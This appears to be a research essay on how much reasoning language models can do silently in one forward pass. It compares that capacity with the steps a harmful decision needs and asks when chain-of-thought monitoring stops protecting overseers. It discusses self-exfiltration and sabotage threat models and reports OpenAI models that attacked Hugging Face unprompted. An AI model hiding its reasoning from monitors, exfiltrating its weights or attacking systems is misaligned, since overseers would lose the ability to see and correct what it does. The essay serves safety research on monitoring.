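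Mixture-of-experts models can do some reasoning silently. One of them, DeepSeek V3, solved small systems of equations without written steps in the experiments by Brauer and colleagues. This result doesn't show whether a dense model would have done better.

Neither Jelassi and colleagues nor Nakamura and colleagues settle the question, because their mathematics tests let the models write out solutions. A proper test would use questions with one-token answers and compare models that have the same training data and number of layers, varying only the number of experts and how many are active. Nakamura and colleagues have published their models, so others could run a small version of this test now. Those models are probably too weak for much more than two-step questions, but the results would still be better evidence than a comparison between unrelated models.

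### Has depth grown?

The number of layers has changed little for models of a given size. The table combines figures from Hu and colleagues, Gahtan and colleagues, and Fahim and Karim. Its oldest model is GPT-3, from 2020, and its newest family is Qwen3.5.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 28 |
| OLMo-2 | 7 | 32 |
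| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 | 32 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 48 |
| OLMo-2 | 13 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 48 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 64 |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 80 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 96 |
| PaLM | 540 | 118 |

Depth depends much more on a model's size than on its age. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5, models of similar size gained at most four layers, and the smallest ones lost four. But depth grows slowly with size. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, has 360 times as many parameters as the smallest model in the table but only about four times as many layers. Most of the extra parameters come from its greater width, which is 18,432, compared with 12,288 in GPT-3 and 8,192 in Llama 3 70B.

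The largest models of 2026 may follow a different pattern, and their developers often don't publish the number of layers. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that the depth of computation in its models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even within that limit, a model that grew from 60 layers to 120 could follow lists of instructions several thousand times as long, if it used the extra layers as efficiently as the small networks trained by Merrill and Sabharwal did. Large models have so far used their layers much less efficiently, so how much silent reasoning they can do depends at least as much on training as on the number of layers.

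## When one pass could hold enough dangerous thinking

Overseers can't tell from a model's size or design when to stop relying on its written reasoning, because training can improve silent reasoning even when the number of layers barely changes. It is more useful to compare $C$, the number of serial steps a model can reliably carry out in one forward pass, with $D$, the number of steps a harmful decision takes between one checked output and the next if the model writes none of them down. While $C$ is smaller than $D$, the model has to write some of its reasoning down. Once $C$ reaches $D$, it can make the decision silently, and step supervision no longer guarantees that overseers will have anything to read.

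A model that could do enough dangerous reasoning in a single pass won't necessarily do harm. It may have no tendency to, it may write out its reasoning anyway, and overseers can still check its actions.

Both numbers have to count the same kind of step. A model that can chain five facts may be able to follow dozens of simple instructions, because its layers can merge them. The same model may fail at three steps if each requires predicting how a person will react. So each kind of task has its own $C$ and $D$. The comparison also assumes that hidden results can't build up from one token to the next. In a model that carries a hidden state through its whole answer, $C$ would grow with the length of the answer and would exceed any fixed $D$ if the answer were long enough.

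### Harms that need a long plan

Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks probably require difficult reasoning. Their examples are sabotage and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control. Both require planning ahead and avoiding detection, so the model needs working memory to track what it has done and what comes next.

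An ordinary transformer that follows a plan over many outputs must either record the plan in text, which overseers can read, or work it out again at every output. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained works out its plan again at every move, and it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. Working out a long plan each time adds steps to every decision, so $D$ is probably high for such plans.

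Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* that several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. So a long and harmful operation left readable reasoning behind, but the incident doesn't show that the models needed to write that reasoning down.

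OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar assessment of what was then the company's newest model. It reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but that the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". That would mean $C$ is still below $D$ for complex tasks. OpenAI bases this on seeing no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary text, which is weaker support than a direct measurement of how much reasoning it can do silently. The range of "lower reasoning tasks" also grows as models become able to do more in one pass.

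Continual learning, in which models keep learning while in use, might shorten long plans. Replying to a comment on *13 arguments about a transition to neuralese AIs*, the essay's author argues that this wouldn't matter much, because reasoning too deep for a single pass has to go through text regardless of where the model learned its facts. That is true of reasoning the model still has to do, but a model that had stored an earlier conclusion in its weights could recall it in one step instead of deriving it again, so $D$ would fall for later decisions. Overseers would have had a chance to read the original derivation, possibly weeks before it mattered.

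### Harms that need very little

Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous actions take little reasoning, and they expect such actions to become more common as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. An AI system that approves large payments, or decides whether a safety report needs a second look, can do serious damage with one wrong answer, and reaching that answer may take only one or two steps of reasoning. Subramani estimates that GPT-6 Astra can chain four or five facts, which suggests that $C$ has already passed $D$ for decisions like these.

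Trusting a model with more permissions lowers $D$ because the model needs less planning to do harm. An outsider who wants to misuse a payment system has to find a way in, but a model already authorized to make payments doesn't. A company can therefore lose the protection it gets from supervising written reasoning just by giving the same model a job with more authority.

Overseers therefore have some control over $D$. If a payment needs a second approval from an independent reviewer, one bad answer can't cause the harm alone. Limiting how much money one decision can move, or delaying when it takes effect, also helps. For harms with a very low $D$, overseers have to rely mainly on such checks on the action itself, because watching the chain of thought more closely won't make a two-step decision any longer.

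*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) explains that monitoring written reasoning lets OpenAI observe the capability a model gains from reasoning in text. OpenAI never expected this monitoring to expose everything, and misaligned tendencies that don't rely on the text may never appear there. As $C$ rises, more of what a model can do goes unobserved, even if written reasoning improves just as quickly.

### An example with invented numbers

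Suppose that $C$ is 3 today and that one harmful decision has a $D$ of 24 and another a $D$ of 96. These numbers are invented, and so are the growth rates that follow. If $C$ doubles every $T$ years from its present value $C_0$, the time until it reaches $D$ is

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{D}{C_0}$$

If it gains $g$ steps a year instead, the time is

$$t = \frac{D - C_0}{g}$$

The table compares a doubling every year with a gain of one step a year. It also shows the results if $C$ is 6 today, twice the assumed value.

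| Growth of $C$ | $C$ today | Years until $C$ = 24 | Years until $C$ = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Doubles every year | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Gains one step a year | 3 | 21 | 93 |
| Gains one step a year | 6 | 18 | 90 |

Being wrong about today's $C$ by a factor of two changes the answer by one year with yearly doubling and three years with steady gains. Being wrong about the type of growth can change it by decades. Raising $D$ from 24 to 96 adds 72 years with steady gains but only two with yearly doubling.

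Under doubling, only the ratio of $D$ to $C$ matters, so an error of a given factor has the same effect in either. But testers can measure $C$ fairly well, while informed people could disagree about $D$ by a factor of 100, which is between six and seven doublings.

Nobody knows whether the limit grows by a fixed number of hops or by a fixed factor from one model to the next. Subramani's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra imply a gain of about two hops, or a factor of about 1.8, but one comparison isn't enough to tell which pattern holds. Adding two hops three more times would bring the limit to between 10 and 11 hops, while multiplying it by 1.8 three more times would bring it to about 26.

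We can't settle this from theory either, because extra layers raise $C$ exponentially only for steps the network can merge. $C$ might also grow in jumps, for example if a developer increased the number of loops in a looped model.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

The word "reliably" in the definition of $C$ makes a large difference. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. A ten-step chain therefore succeeds about 35% of the time when each step is 90% reliable, and about 90% of the time when each step is 99% reliable.

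With 90% accuracy per step, a chain can have at most six steps and still succeed at least half the time. With 99% accuracy, it can have 68. If the whole chain has to succeed at least 90% of the time, these limits fall to one step and ten steps.

Which standard is right depends on what happens after a failure. A model that fails without anyone noticing may get another chance, so a 35% success rate could be enough. Suppose instead that overseers catch half of the failed attempts and withdraw the model the first time they catch one. The chance that it ever succeeds is then

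$$\frac{0.35}{0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.5} \approx 52\%$$

If overseers catch 90% of failures, the model's chance of success is 37%, only slightly higher than with a single attempt. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model keeps trying. The same gap between $C$ and $D$ therefore gives more protection when overseers are good at noticing failed attempts, because a model would need a much more reliable chain of reasoning to pose the same risk.

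### Why counting operations doesn't settle it

It would be convenient to have a limit below which all unwritten computation is safe. In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts and memories?*, Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, proposes a similar limit for a different purpose, to decide whether an AI system still relies mainly on text. His limit allows information to go through at most 100,000 serial operations before it has to pass through words. Roger counts two operations for each attention step and two for each feedforward step. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so one pass takes about 400 operations, and the limit would allow about 250 passes in a row without a word.

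That is far too generous as a safety limit. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 essay, quotes Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute on a similar proposal. Irving had asked experts on circuit complexity, and so far they agreed that limiting a circuit's depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. He calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". He may be right, because in the pointer problem ten rounds of doubling are enough to follow a chain of about 1,000 steps.

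Counts of operations also depend on what counts as one operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for one pass of Gemma 3 27B is about 30 times the figure for GPT-3, a much larger model, because they break each layer into smaller operations. Finding out how many reasoning steps fit into a pass requires testing the model.

### What forecasters expect

The most relevant public forecasts are about neuralese, which is reasoning that a model passes on as numbers instead of words. Schulz set up two prediction markets about it on Manifold, where people bet play money. *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* covers any of the three to five best models (SOTA means "state of the art"), and *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* covers all of them. A model counts only if its design lets internal numbers go through part of the network an arbitrary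 number of times without becoming tokens.

A third market, Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?*, uses a looser definition. Its creator has indicated that a model would count if it reuses a block of layers. The table shows traders' probabilities for the start of each year.

| Question | Date of prices | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
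| At least one top model uses neuralese | December 2025 | 38% | 54% | 66% | 87% |
| All top models use neuralese | December 2025 | 34% | 55% | 62% | 69% |
| The best model reasons in latent space | April 2026 | 39% | 57% | 65% | – |

These prices deserve little weight. For 2028, traders rated it slightly more likely that *all* top models would use neuralese than that at least one would, which is inconsistent because the first outcome includes the second. Each of Schulz's markets had only a handful of traders, so nobody had corrected the mistake. The prices also predate the reports about GPT-6 Astra. If Astra does loop its layers a small, fixed number of times, it might meet the third market's criteria but not those of Schulz's two, which require an arbitrary number of loops.

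Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that collects predictions without betting, gave similar dates. In August 2025, the median forecast of the 13 people answering Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) was June 2027. The middle half of their forecasts ran from September 2026 to September 2028, and they gave a 10% chance of no release before 2030. By November 2025, there were 49 forecasters and the estimate had moved to December 2027.

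In February 2026, traders in another Manifold market, *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese" ...*, gave a 70% chance that this would happen by the end of 2030. The criterion is whether people can follow the model's thinking, so thinking in a mixture of text and images would probably count as well. In December 2025, traders in Roger's Manifold market, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, gave a 47% chance that text would still be the main medium of thought in the first AI system that could speed up AI progress thirtyfold. Text would qualify in that market even with Roger's generous limit of 100,000 operations.

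None of these forecasts gives a date for $C$ reaching $D$, because they concern architecture, not what a single pass can do. The third market in the table excludes work within one pass, since every language model already does some. A model with two loops could satisfy that market while barely improving at reasoning without writing. Better training could also double an ordinary model's $C$ without affecting any of the prices. The forecasts are mainly useful for judging the view that new architectures will matter first, and they suggest roughly even odds of such a change by 2028.

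Even a change of architecture might raise $C$ less than its critics fear. The essay on Astra's architecture includes an AI-written summary of the research on looped models. According to this summary, larger looped models now use fewer loops, down from an average of 32 in Geiping and colleagues' model to four in Ouro and two in Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026. The essay's author guesses that Astra uses three or four, and now worries less about a race towards hundreds. But this is a guess about frontier models based on much smaller ones, and developers chose those numbers to get good performance for their money at the time.

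Pachocki told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). In his essay, he gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on written reasoning. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, and they are getting better at controlling their own reasoning. The third reason, and the only one about $C$, is that better pretraining makes models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

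Pachocki's forecast deserves more weight than the market prices, because he sees results that outsiders don't and has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in OpenAI's main method of monitoring. He gives no date for when a single pass might hold a dangerous plan, but he expects AI progress in general to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", which would require developers to hold back models they could otherwise build or release. Competing companies might not do that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, warned in a reply that Kahn quotes that others might go further with less readable designs even if OpenAI doesn't.

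### Signs that the margin is shrinking

Without a dated forecast, developers have to track the gap themselves. Schulz points out that they can start now by running their existing tests for dangerous capabilities with and without written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues recommend testing silent reasoning on tasks where a model acts as an agent, not only on puzzles.

A developer could track $C$ by recording the longest chain of steps that each new model completes silently at 50% and 90% success, using steps from the dangerous task itself. The test would have to stay equally difficult across releases. Three or four releases might begin to show whether $C$ grows linearly or exponentially, and versions saved during training could add data points.

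$D$ is harder to measure, but a developer can measure how much written reasoning a model needs to complete a dangerous task. The model attempts the task in a closed test environment, first with plenty of room for written reasoning and then with less and less, until it fails. Suppose three successive models need at least 2,000, 500 and 100 tokens of reasoning (again, invented numbers). All three would count as safe in a test of whether a model can do the task with no writing, but the falling minimum would show the margin shrinking well before a model failed that test. Part of the fall might come from terser writing, so testers would also need to check how much each remaining token conveys.

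Shorter reasoning in everyday use is a weaker sign. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was unintentional. The change could come from more computation inside each pass or from training that happens to favour short answers. Raschka notes that looping could reduce the number of reasoning tokens a model needs, but that moving to a larger ordinary model, such as from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol, would too.

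Developers can also score how much a monitor learns from the text. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three types of test for this and a metric for tracking the results over time. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* uses these tests to study how monitorability changes with thinking time, reinforcement learning and pretraining. Such scores can help a developer find which part of training lowers monitorability. But they don't measure $C$, because a model that writes from habit could keep a high score after it no longer needed to write.

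Published figures on depth would have given little warning of Astra's jump in silent reasoning. In the essay on Astra's architecture, Ryan Greenblatt asks for details that would be more informative:

- whether the developer could easily run the model at a much greater depth than it does now, perhaps after a small amount of extra training
- whether the model's silent reasoning is well above the existing trend
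- whether the new design makes it natural to add much more depth in the next model

If a model's number of loops can be adjusted, measuring $C$ at the usual setting shows only what the model can do today. Testers should also report the score at the setting where silent reasoning is best.

A developer then has to decide in advance on the smallest acceptable margin, which depends on how long a replacement safeguard would take to develop and test. Pachocki's candidates include monitors with direct access to a model's activations. Another, which he described to reporters in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), is getting models to write down more of their reasoning. If the work takes two years and $C$ doubles every year, it has to begin by the time $C$ reaches a quarter of $D$, or six steps with the invented $D$ of 24. If $C$ gains only one step a year,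 the developer could wait until $C$ reaches 22.

Korbak and colleagues suggest that if the warning comes during training, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model whose reasoning is still readable. They also suggest that developers explain publicly why they went ahead with a design that makes reasoning harder to monitor. Both steps have drawbacks, since the earlier version may be less capable and a competitor may not follow. For this reason, Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications. Limiting only the number of layers or loops would miss gains from training, so the standard would also need to limit what models can do without writing anything down.
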